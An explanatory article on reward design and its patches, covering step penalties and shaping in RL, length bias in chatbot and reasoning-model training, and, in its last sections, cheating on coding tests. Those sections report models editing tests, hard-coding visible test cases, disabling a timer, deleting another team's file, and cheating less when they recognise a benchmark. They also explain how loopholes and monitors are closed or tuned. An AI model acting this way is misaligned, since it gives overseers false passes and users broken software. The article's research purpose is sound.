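Suppose each step costs 1. A goal worth 10 is 30 steps away, and a pit that costs 10 and ends the run is two steps away. Reaching the goal returns 10 − 30 = −20, and jumping into the pit returns −10 − 2 = −12, so the agent chooses the pit. Changing any one of the five numbers far enough reverses the choice:

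| Change | Return from goal | Return from pit | Agent prefers the goal if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step costs 0.5 | −5 | −11 | a step costs less than about 0.71 |
| The goal is worth 20 | −10 | −12 | the goal is worth more than 18 |
| The pit costs 20 | −20 | −22 | the pit costs more than 18 |
| The goal is 20 steps away | −10 | −12 | the goal is less than 22 steps away |
| The pit is 12 steps away | −20 | −22 | the pit is more than 10 steps away |

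The agent prefers the goal to the pit when the goal reward plus the pit penalty is greater than the step penalty times the extra steps needed to reach the goal. In the original example, 10 + 10 is less than 1 × 28, so the agent prefers the pit.

A step penalty that works on a short task can therefore fail on a longer one. If the goal is 300 steps away, the penalty has to be below about 0.07 per step, and a penalty that small may do little to discourage dawdling on short tasks.

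An inexperienced agent has a harder choice than the table suggests, because it doesn't yet know the shortest route. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, an agent that reaches the goal after 100 steps gets −40, while one that falls into the pit gets −11. It may learn to jump into the pit before it discovers the 30-step route. This arithmetic doesn't show how often trained agents actually do this.

Unlike basketball's shot clock, a step cost applies to necessary steps as well as wasted ones. A designer could copy the shot clock by charging nothing for the first 40 steps and 1 for each step after that. The goal would then return 10 and the pit −10. To choose the limit, the designer would need to know roughly how long an honest attempt takes.

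Discounting is another way to make an agent hurry. The designer chooses a discount factor γ slightly below 1 and multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*. With γ at 0.99 and no step cost, the goal is worth about 7.4 at the start and the pit about −9.8. Discounting reduces the value of a distant goal but never makes it negative, so the agent has no reason to prefer the pit.

However, discounting also rewards an agent for putting off a punishment. A penalty of 10 counts as 9.8 if it is two steps away but only 3.7 if it is 100 steps away. An agent that expects to lose therefore gains from delay, and if it has a pause button, it should pause the game indefinitely, as Murphy's program did in Tetris.

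### An agent that can't see the clock

Designers also limit the number of steps in a run, partly so that a stuck agent doesn't stay that way for the rest of its training. The limit causes a problem if the agent has no information about how much time is left.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, and each run stops after 100 steps. If it is standing steadily at step 10, it can expect another 90 points, but at step 90 it can expect only 10. Many RL methods estimate the future reward from each situation and then encourage actions that turn out better than the estimate. A robot that can't see the clock can't tell these two situations apart, so its estimate for both settles somewhere around 50. Its early actions then seem to turn out better than expected and its late actions worse, so training credits or blames them for a difference caused by the time remaining.

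Without a clock, the agent also can't adapt its plans to the time left. If a reward of 1 is five steps away and a reward of 5 is 20 steps away in the other direction, it should go for the larger reward with 30 steps left and the smaller one with ten left. But it has to make the same choice in both cases, like a basketball team that doesn't know whether the period is about to end.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Fabio Pardo and colleagues proposed different remedies depending on what the limit is for. When the limit is part of the task, as in a timed game, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input.

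When the time limit is only a convenience in training, as for a robot that will eventually have to walk for hours, the training method should add the estimated value of the state the agent has reached at the cut-off, rather than treat the cut-off as the end of the task. For example, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor γ of 0.99, staying upright forever is worth 100. If the cut-off counts as the end, the last step before it appears to be worth only 1. With the correction, that step is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, the same as any other step.

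The correction also closes a loophole created by step penalties. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step, is far from the goal and has 12 steps left. If training treats the cut-off as the end of the task, the agent can do nothing, lose 12 points and face no further penalty. If training instead adds the estimated penalty for the steps still needed to reach the goal, the agent can't avoid that penalty by running out the clock.

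Letting an agent observe the time remaining can create a new exploit. A running robot rewarded for forward speed can throw itself forwards on the last step, because the run ends before the fall can reduce its reward. Baseball pitchers likewise learned to use the pitch clock's countdown to unsettle batters.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

A designer can also reward progress in a way that gives the agent no reason to go in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) set out the method in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer first gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from *s* to a new situation *s*′, it receives its normal reward plus

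γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

The proof depends on cancellation. With γ equal to 1, an agent that goes from *A* to *B* to *C* receives Φ(*B*) − Φ(*A*) and then Φ(*C*) − Φ(*B*). The two Φ(*B*) terms cancel, leaving Φ(*C*) − Φ(*A*). With discounting, the same thing happens over a run of *T* steps, and the total is

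γ^*T* × Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation).

If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the total shaping reward depends only on where the run starts. The same is true if the run never ends, because discounting shrinks the contribution of the latest state's potential to nothing. Every policy that starts from the same place therefore receives the same total from shaping, so the extra reward can't make one policy better than another.

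On the bicycle, the agent would gain 30 points on the half of each lap that took it closer to the goal and lose 30 on the other half. With γ below 1, the gains and losses don't cancel exactly, but stalling still earns no more shaping reward than going to the goal. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, γ is 0.99, and the agent stands still ten metres away. It receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step. If it stood there forever, its discounted total would be 10, the same shaping reward it would have received by going to the goal, and it would miss the reward for getting there.

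The pit example shows how this differs from a step cost. Without either patch, the goal returns 10 and the pit −10, a difference of 20. Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, and zero once the run has ended, with γ equal to 1. Every run that ends then receives a total of 30 in shaping reward, so the goal returns 40 and the pit 20. The goal is still ahead by 20, whereas the step cost of 1 put it behind by 8.

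Setting the potential to zero at the end of a run is essential. If the designer forgets this and a real deadline stops the run, the agent keeps the reward it earned for getting close to the goal, as NHL teams keep the overtime point. It might then hover near the goal until time runs out. Setting the potential to zero takes that reward back on the last step.

A flat step penalty is harmless in a task that never ends, because every policy receives the same penalty. It affects the agent's choices only when runs can end at different times, and then it makes every ending more attractive, including a bad one.

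Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some task unless the designer can assume more about how the task works. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, points out that this part of the proof needs an assumption about which moves between situations are possible. It also traces the main result to Porteus (1975) and credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending it to potentials that change over time.

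Shaping that doesn't follow the formula often works too. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote rewards of this kind, and the repaired versions led to 97.6 per cent success on the key-and-door task. A bonus that the agent can collect only once, such as for picking up the key, can still distort its choices, but the agent can't earn more by repeating the action.

Potential-based shaping also can't repair a wrong base reward. It changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If the boat's base reward is the points it gets for hitting blocks, and circling is the best way to score them, circling remains the best policy under any choice of potentials. The formula protects designers from mistakes in the hints they add, but they still have to specify the right base reward.

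### Repairing a reward over several rounds

When a reward is wrong, designers change it, retrain the agent and check the result. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 automated this process. They offer little evidence on how exploits develop, because their results are mostly the agent's scores and seldom show which exploit each change stopped or what replaced it.

Wang and colleagues come closest to describing what went wrong. They allowed up to three rounds of repair. In each round, they trained an agent briefly, usually for 500 runs, ran automatic checks for problems, and then had the language model rewrite the reward. One check flagged reward hacking if the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, a pattern that fits the agent walking in circles.

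The results varied greatly from task to task:

| Task | No shaping | One attempt at a reward | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door (DoorKey-8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| Corridor with a key (KeyCorridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| Avoiding lava (LavaGap) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |

On the lava task, the first change to the reward did harm and the repairs recovered only part of the loss, so leaving the original reward alone would have been better.

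The hacking alarm failed on two tasks in which simulated bodies had to run or hop. These tasks had no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero, while average rewards were around 2,000. The alarm therefore went off in every round, and the language model kept removing parts of the reward that had been working. On the hopping task, agents trained with the repaired rewards scored 525 on average, compared with 882 for an agent that used the standard reward for the same total number of runs. Wang and colleagues replaced the alarm with a check on whether scores were rising or falling, which ended the false alarms but didn't improve performance on the hopping task.

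Soccer referees limited the damage from the old six-second rule by ignoring it, but the language model acted on every false alarm.

It is also unclear how much the repair rounds contributed. When the language model received only the scores, success in the corridor fell to 11.5 per cent. When it also received a fixed list of common mistakes, but no diagnosis of the last round's failures, success was 70.7 per cent. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave three language models the same full instructions before their first attempt and compared results with and without repair. None of the six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from repair. A designer may therefore gain more from studying known exploits beforehand than from waiting for each one to appear.

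*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests repair on rewards with known faults. In one traffic task, the reward was the average speed of vehicles, and the self-driving cars learned to block a slip road to keep slower traffic off the motorway. In each round, the method compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy and learns a correction from judgments about which is better. It mainly lowers rewards that were too high and is designed to leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

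*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that its method beat or matched every rival in all four tasks, with most of the advantage appearing within two rounds. Some rivals' performance fluctuated, or declined as they received more judgments, because a small change in the reward could change behaviour a lot. Without the restriction on what it could correct, the new method also became less stable and started to overvalue the reference policy's mistakes.

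The repaired reward held up under longer training in the traffic task and a pandemic lockdown task. In a task about giving insulin to a diabetic patient, the patch seemed sound at first, but longer training eventually made the results worse. The judgments in these experiments were also simulated from the true reward, whereas human judges would have had to recognise bad behaviour for themselves.

Another problem is that a new round can lose earlier gains. *R²E* (2026) points out that many automated methods build only on the latest round, so if that round goes badly, they discard better rewards from earlier rounds. It instead keeps a pool of the best rewards so far. *MLREF* (2026) keeps a pool of reusable parts, and reports scores 25.2 per cent higher than earlier methods on movement tasks and 6.6 per cent higher on object-handling tasks. The table tennis authorities likewise returned to an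 earlier time limit in 1938.

The broadest comparison is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which tests six published methods on simulated robots. Extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because later rounds mostly adjusted the weights in a formula without changing its structure. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped, including keeping the version of the agent that had scored best during training.

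Policies with higher scores often didn't behave better. Of 67 policies trained to control a humanoid robot, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward for tasks such as walking and crawling. Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm with more than three kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

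The study used only two raters, both involved in the research, so it provides little evidence about how natural a movement looks to people in general. But the researchers also wrote simple policies by hand and found that hopping backwards or rocking in place scored about as well as the trained policies. More rounds of repair won't remove an exploit like that if the same faulty score is used to choose which repairs to keep. Designers can test for this before training by scripting a few policies that plainly don't do the task and checking their scores.

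## Patches against overlong answers from language models

Language models learned to write too much for two main reasons. The models that scored chatbots' answers rated long ones higher. Later, a common method for training models to reason penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. Like sports rules that reward stalling, both favored going on longer even when it didn't improve the result.

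### How length came to earn reward

Developers often train chatbots on preferences. People, or sometimes other models, choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict these choices. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot towards answers the reward model scores highly. People tend to favour longer answers, which is reasonable up to a point because longer answers often contain more information.

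*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied overlong answers in small models trained on general questions, technical questions and dialogues. In all three datasets, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one. But the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length (0.55 to 0.72). After RL, the average answer to the general questions grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230.

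Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting answers into 20-token bands and comparing scores before and after RL within each band. On general questions, improvement within bands made up only 2 per cent of the gain, and the rest came from moving to longer bands. The within-band share was 27 per cent for dialogues and 53 per cent for technical questions, where answers had been close to the length limit from the start. The 2 per cent is a rough estimate, because few answers from before and after RL fell in the same band. When training kept the model closer to its starting point, the share was 15 per cent.

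They then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target length − 1|.

On general questions, other language models preferred the answers produced by training on length to those from before RL 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the full reward model. On dialogues, the figures were 64 and 63 per cent. The judges may have been biased towards length too, but that can't be the whole explanation, because taking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer text but won only 48 per cent of the time on general questions and 52 per cent on dialogues. Training on length seems to have made the answers more descriptive as well.

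The early patches were disappointing. Subtracting reward for length stopped training from working on two of the three tasks. On the third, dialogues, it cut answers from 94 tokens to 72, but judges preferred them to the unpatched model's answers only 44 per cent of the time. Balancing the preference data by length removed the correlation with length on general questions, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than chance, which suggests it had learned little about those answers except their length.

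### Scoring answers as if they were equally long

Automatic evaluations had the same weakness. AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own normal answers from 50 to 64.3 per cent. Asking it to be concise cut the rate to 22.9 per cent.

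*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) patched the scoring with a regression. It predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. The correlation between the benchmark's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction had less effect on other models. The gap between Claude 2.1's concise and detailed answers shrank only from 15 percentage points to 12, though detailed answers may sometimes be better.

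The patch also created an exploit. A developer could cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that beat the baseline at about the same length. The regression would then attribute the losses to short length and predict that the model would do very well at full length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on answers from GPT-4, the score rose from 3.7 under the old system to 25.9. They therefore changed the regression to attribute poor results to the model first and to length second, which cut the score to 12.2 with almost no effect on entries that didn't use the exploit. They looked for the exploit before anyone used it, as soccer's rulemakers did when they anticipated that goalkeepers would fall on the ball to delay the eight-second count, but their fix only partly closed it.

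### Other biases in place of length

Correcting a reward model for length can go too far. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tested such a correction on *RM-Bench*, where the better answer is the more elaborate one in easy comparisons and the plainer one in hard comparisons. Correcting for length alone raised accuracy on the hard comparisons from 42 to 72 per cent, but cut it on the easy ones from 87.6 to 46.3 per cent. The reward model had gone from overvaluing elaborate answers to undervaluing them, and its average on a broader test fell from 74.0 to 64.6. This was a single run. A gentler method in the same paper lost only 1.5 points on the broader test, but gained only 12 on the hard comparisons.

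A correction may also fail on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that one reward model's correlation with length rose from 0.37 to 0.44 when the correction was applied to data outside the set used to build it. Two similar tests found no significant change.

Even a perfect correction for length would leave other surface features to exploit. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks and words copied from the question. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that patching one bias redirects training towards others, and that the most likely replacements for length are confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user). This displacement would arguably be a bad exchange, since readers can spot an overlong answer more easily than an overconfident one. A developer who patches length should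 therefore measure confidence and sycophancy before and after the change.

Grading answers against a checklist instead of a general impression of quality doesn't solve the problem either. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues on scoring rubrics in which 90.2 per cent of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something. Longer answers tended to meet more of those criteria.

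*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that gamed its reward for naming the emotions in a recording. The score ignored redundant synonyms, so adding emotion words could only improve the chances of a match, and the model produced long lists. The patch multiplied the reward by a factor that penalised naming too many emotions compared with the reference answer. This is narrower than a general length penalty because it counts only emotion words, which the model was using as padding.

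### The penalty that long answers diluted

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers often train them on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer, so no reward model can favour length. The chains of thought still grew during training, and many researchers took this as a sign of improved reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth could come from a flaw in the training method.

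The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times. It compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. But it averages each attempt's reward or penalty over its tokens. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer comes to 0.01 per token if the answer has 100 tokens, but 0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For correct answers, the same averaging favours shorter ones.

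Liu and colleagues found the same mistake, dividing by length, in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked. PPO is an older RL method, and its published formula doesn't include this division. They suspect that programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, which packs text into blocks of equal length, so dividing by the length is harmless there.

The correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, so the penalty on each token in a wrong answer doesn't depend on the answer's length. It also removes a second adjustment that gave extra weight to problems the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed.

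On a small Qwen model, answers under the original method kept getting longer even as the reward improved more slowly. The correction stopped this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on five mathematics benchmarks, without reducing accuracy. Answers still grew somewhat under the corrected method while the reward was rising, so some of the extra reasoning was probably useful.

Separate experiments support the diagnosis. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than one trained only on correct answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, presents Dr. GRPO as a standard fix.

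The correction worked well because it removed the advantage of longer answers rather than adding a new penalty to offset it. College football made a similar change when it let officials restore time that the defense had run off the clock with the help of a twelfth player.

### Four ways to limit reasoning

Fixing the averaging doesn't make a model stop as soon as it has an answer. *Concise-9B* (2026) interrupted a nine-billion-parameter model at regular intervals and made it answer immediately. Between 54 and 64 per cent of its reasoning tokens came after its answer had stopped changing. That overstates how much a developer could safely cut, because it's only clear afterwards that further checking didn't change the answer.

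Developers have tried several ways to control answer length. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested a fixed maximum and a soft penalty for answers near it. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared each answer's length with the lengths of other attempts at the same problem. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to reason for a length the user requests. In the table, *L* is an answer's length in tokens, and AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students.

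| Patch | Effect on reward | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum | Penalty for any answer cut off at the limit | 30% on AIME, or 36% if training ignores cut-off answers | Capped; no average given with the scores |
| Soft penalty | 0 up to 16,384 tokens, then (16,384 − *L*) ÷ 4,096, then −1 beyond 20,480 | Rises from 38% to 41% on AIME | Capped at 20,480; no average given with the scores |
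| Relative penalty | 0.5 − (*L* − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest), but never above 0 for a wrong answer | 60.8% on AIME, against 77.5% for the long-reasoning model | 3,272 tokens on average |
| Requested length | −0.0003 for each token above or below the request | About 1 point lower than without length control | Average within about 3% of the request on mathematics |

The rows come from different models, so they don't show which patch is best.

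The fixed maximum did harm because it punished good reasoning for being long, much as soccer's six-second limit also applied to goalkeepers who were honestly looking for a teammate. Ignoring the cut-off answers helped, but it encourages a model to ramble when it can't solve a problem, because a wrong answer earns a penalty only if it finishes within the limit.

The soft penalty lowers the reward for overlong answers, by 0.5 at 18,432 tokens. *DAPO* gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer that long still scores far higher than a short wrong one. Like the shot clock, the penalty doesn't affect ordinary lengths. The gain of three percentage points is only about one more problem out of 30. *DAPO* also added its patches one after another, so the effect might differ without the earlier ones.

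*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to limit the length of a model's reasoning by training it on examples. The developers cut off chains of thought at 20,000 tokens, added the marker that ends the reasoning, and trained the model to imitate the result. On a science test, the share of answers that ran too long rose from 18.2 to 49.6 per cent. The developers suspect the model picked up habits that prolong reasoning, such as starting one paragraph after another with "Alternatively", because all the examples were long. They then tried training only on the end marker, so that the model wouldn't imitate the reasoning before it.

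The relative penalty still allows long answers to hard problems, because it compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem. Three correct attempts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens would receive 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Du and colleagues found that the penalty slowed learning early on, so they introduced it later. They also reduced the maximum length, so the short model's lower accuracy isn't due to this penalty alone.

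Training a model to match a requested length makes it use all the tokens requested. If a user asks for 3,600 tokens and the model needs only 600, stopping there lowers its reward by 0.0003 × 3,000 = 0.9, nearly as much as the 1 it gets for a correct answer. Basketball teams run down the shot clock because it helps them, but the model writes more than it needs to because the designer's reward penalizes stopping early.

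Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version that treats the request as a maximum:

reward for a correct answer = 0.5 + α × (requested length − actual length), kept between 0 and 1.

The constant α sets how much each token affects the reward, and a wrong answer gets zero reward. This version matched the accuracy of the model without length control and sometimes used half as many tokens as the exact-length version.

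The exact-length version was also less accurate than the 3 per cent error in the table suggests, because answers that were too long cancelled out those that were too short. Without this cancellation, the error was about 18 per cent, which longer training reduced to 10. On general-knowledge questions, the average length differed from the requested length by about 40 per cent, mostly when the user asked for long reasoning that the question didn't need.

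### When every attempt is wrong

Length penalties can do the most damage on the hardest problems. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when every attempt in a group is wrong, all of them score the same on correctness, so any reward for brevity makes training favor the shorter wrong answers.

The relative penalty doesn't avoid this, even though it never gives a wrong answer a bonus. Suppose three wrong attempts have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. They receive 0, 0 and −0.5, an average of −0.17, so the two shorter ones are above average. If training used GRPO's original scaling, which divides by the spread of the rewards, the three attempts would count as 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. A group with one correct answer and two wrong ones gets 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71 from correctness alone. Training would therefore push the model to stop sooner on problems it can't solve as strongly as it pushes the model to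 answer correctly.

*EFRame* avoids this by rewarding only correctness whenever possible. *DAPO* discards problems on which the attempts are all right or all wrong, because they provide no training signal when correctness is the only reward. The filter also prevents a length penalty from becoming the only signal on those problems. Adding it raised accuracy on AIME from 42 to 50 per cent, the largest gain from any of *DAPO*'s patches.

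### Gaming or a plain trade-off

A length penalty can make a model less accurate even when the model isn't gaming it. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) examines a common formula that gives a correct answer 1 minus a small penalty per token and a wrong answer 0, and reports that it often lowers performance. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, and that checking the work doubles an answer from 2,000 tokens to 4,000 but raises the chance of being right from 80 to 85 per cent. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 without the check and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 with it, so a model that skips the check is following the formula as written. If the developer would have preferred the extra accuracy, the penalty was too high.

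*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) seems to be a case of this. Its length penalty started at 8,000 tokens and removed the whole reward at 16,000. Average reasoning fell to about 4,000 tokens, well below the point where the penalty began, whereas baseball pitchers have drifted towards their limit. The penalty shortened reasoning as intended, but it lowered accuracy to 20.9 per cent, below both the 24.6 per cent after RL without the penalty and the 22.8 per cent before any RL.

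Some methods adjust the length penalty according to difficulty. *APR* (2026) describes several, including one that uses the length of the shortest correct attempt as the target. It warns that these methods still penalise the whole answer without distinguishing needless repetition from necessary steps, so they may remove both. A short correct attempt may also have been a lucky guess.

A model could also meet a token limit by compressing its reasoning into denser text that people find hard to follow. In *L1*, though, the evidence suggests that the model saved tokens at least partly by checking its work less. Words associated with checking and correcting were about half as frequent in its 512-token outputs as in its 4,096-token ones, even after adjusting for length.

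A model's answers can become extremely short even without a length penalty. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would do better, rewarding it for choosing correctly and for using the required format. Late in training, its answers suddenly grew much longer and its reward collapsed. The answers then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to state a choice in the required format, and the reward recovered.

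The paper calls this reward hacking because the model bypassed the reasoning. That is fair if the developers wanted an explanation as well as a prediction. If they only wanted predictions, the model had found a way to make them with much less computation. The reward was about the same with or without the reasoning, so accuracy can't show which description is right. But without the reasoning, people have nothing to inspect for mistakes or signs of cheating.

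## Patches against cheating on coding tests

Developers train language models to program by running tests on the code they write and rewarding them if the tests pass. Each test calls the code with a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Rewarding passed tests avoids reward models' bias towards long answers. But passing the tests is still a proxy for working software, and a model that can edit files and run commands can make the tests pass without writing code that works.

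### Passing without a working program

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding models, describes several ways that models cheat on coding tests. A model can tamper with whatever decides whether its code is correct, for example by editing a test or its expected output. It can also write code that works only for the tests it has seen. If the visible tests of a sorting function use only three lists, a function that stores the sorted versions of those lists will pass, though it can't sort anything else. Models have also searched online for the published fix to the bug they were supposed to repair.

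When a task rewards speed, a model can also cheat by tampering with the timer. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to make a piece of code run faster. o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and disabled a step that the timer needed. When METR asked o3 whether solutions like this matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times, so ignorance of the designer's intention doesn't explain the cheating.

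Researchers define cheating differently, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files, whether or not it affects the score, but doesn't count reading them. One case in *The Verification Horizon* is a model that noticed an instruction to leave the tests alone and created its own separate test file, which many programmers would consider good practice.

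### Rates from 2025 and 2026

METR found that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30 per cent) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only eight of 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent) on a larger set of mostly software tasks. A likely reason is that o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks.

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Forbidding cheating isn't a reliable patch. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a later METR study in which an Anthropic agent used a loophole even though its instructions ruled out cheating and workarounds.

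The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to cheat much less than their rivals' models. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports rates that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, based on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. If each scenario had only one variant, each model had about 125 runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in one of them. The scenarios were not limited to coding tests. In one, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

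A low cheating rate may partly mean that a model recognises tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt models into cheating, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. On a separate speed task with known flaws, Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of its work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured. peralice calls the findings very tentative because they came from a couple of days' work, but they are still a good reason to doubt that a rate measured in an obvious test would hold in ordinary use.

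### Repairing the tests

The most direct patch is to remove the opportunity to cheat. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, has models fix real bugs and restores its known test files before grading, so editing those files achieves nothing. But *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) points out that the tests run in the same container as the model's code, and that the benchmark accepts whatever results the container outputs. Submitted code could therefore change the reported results on almost every task. Restoring the known test files protects only those files, much as soccer's back-pass ban at first covered only kicks. A more thorough repair would record the results somewhere the submitted code can't reach.

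That wouldn't stop a model from writing code that fits only the visible tests. Hidden tests can, because the model doesn't know which inputs to prepare for. *SpecBench* (2026) uses them to measure cheating as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

A program that passes 95 per cent of the visible tests and 60 per cent of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 percentage points. The gap can be calculated without judging intent, but it can't distinguish cheating from honest failure. *SpecBench*, for example, has visible tests that check database commands one at a time. A model that did its best might get each command right and still make mistakes when a hidden test combined them.

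Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems with and without a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests. They trained it ten times, shuffling the problems differently each time. Without any countermeasure, every run ended in cheating, which they defined as cheating answers outnumbering correct ones or correct answers nearly disappearing. When they closed the loophole, the model learned to solve far more problems than it did under the ordinary monitors they tried.

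The model also cheated less when the problems were easier. On the standard problems, its initial success rate was 20 per cent. When Wong and colleagues mixed in easier ones, raising that rate to 49 per cent, the model ended up cheating in only 60 per cent of runs, even with the loophole open and no monitor. Cheating also began about 70 training steps later. A model that can often earn the reward honestly has less to gain from the loophole, and training reinforces its honest attempts before it discovers the loophole. Developers can't rely on easier problems for long because they eventually want models to solve hard ones.

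Accurate grading may not be enough either. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes a model that cheated more after training only on answers that didn't cheat. The answers came from a model whose prompt encouraged cheating. The researchers removed every answer that cheated but kept the reasoning that came before the others. In that reasoning, the model mentioned a test in half of the samples, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32 per cent, and identified one of the tests as wrong in 20 per cent. Training wouldn't normally start from a prompt that encourages cheating, so the effect may be smaller in practice. But the result suggests that a reward based only on final answers can reinforce a way of thinking that the designer didn't want.

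Companies have changed their grading in production, but the published evidence doesn't isolate the effect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It lists improvements to grading during RL alongside other changes, some as early as the pretraining data. The flags also covered misbehaviour other than cheating on tests.

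### Penalising the cheating a monitor catches

A developer who can't close every loophole can add a monitor that reduces the reward when it detects cheating. The monitor might be another language model that reads the code, or a small program called a probe that reads the internal activity of the model being trained.

Whether a penalty works depends on how often the monitor is right and how well the model does honestly. Wong and colleagues gave code 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests. Suppose that every attempt compiles, a flag costs 3, and the monitor judges 90 per cent of attempts correctly. Cheating then earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest model that solves 35 per cent of the problems earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, where the last term is the cost of false accusations. These two results match Wong and colleagues' own estimates, and the same sum gives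 the other values in the table:

| Monitor's accuracy | Cheating | Honest, solving 35% | Honest, solving 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.0 |

At a success rate of 35 per cent, honesty is the better strategy only if the monitor is right more than about 82 per cent of the time. That threshold falls to 70 per cent when the success rate is 60 per cent.

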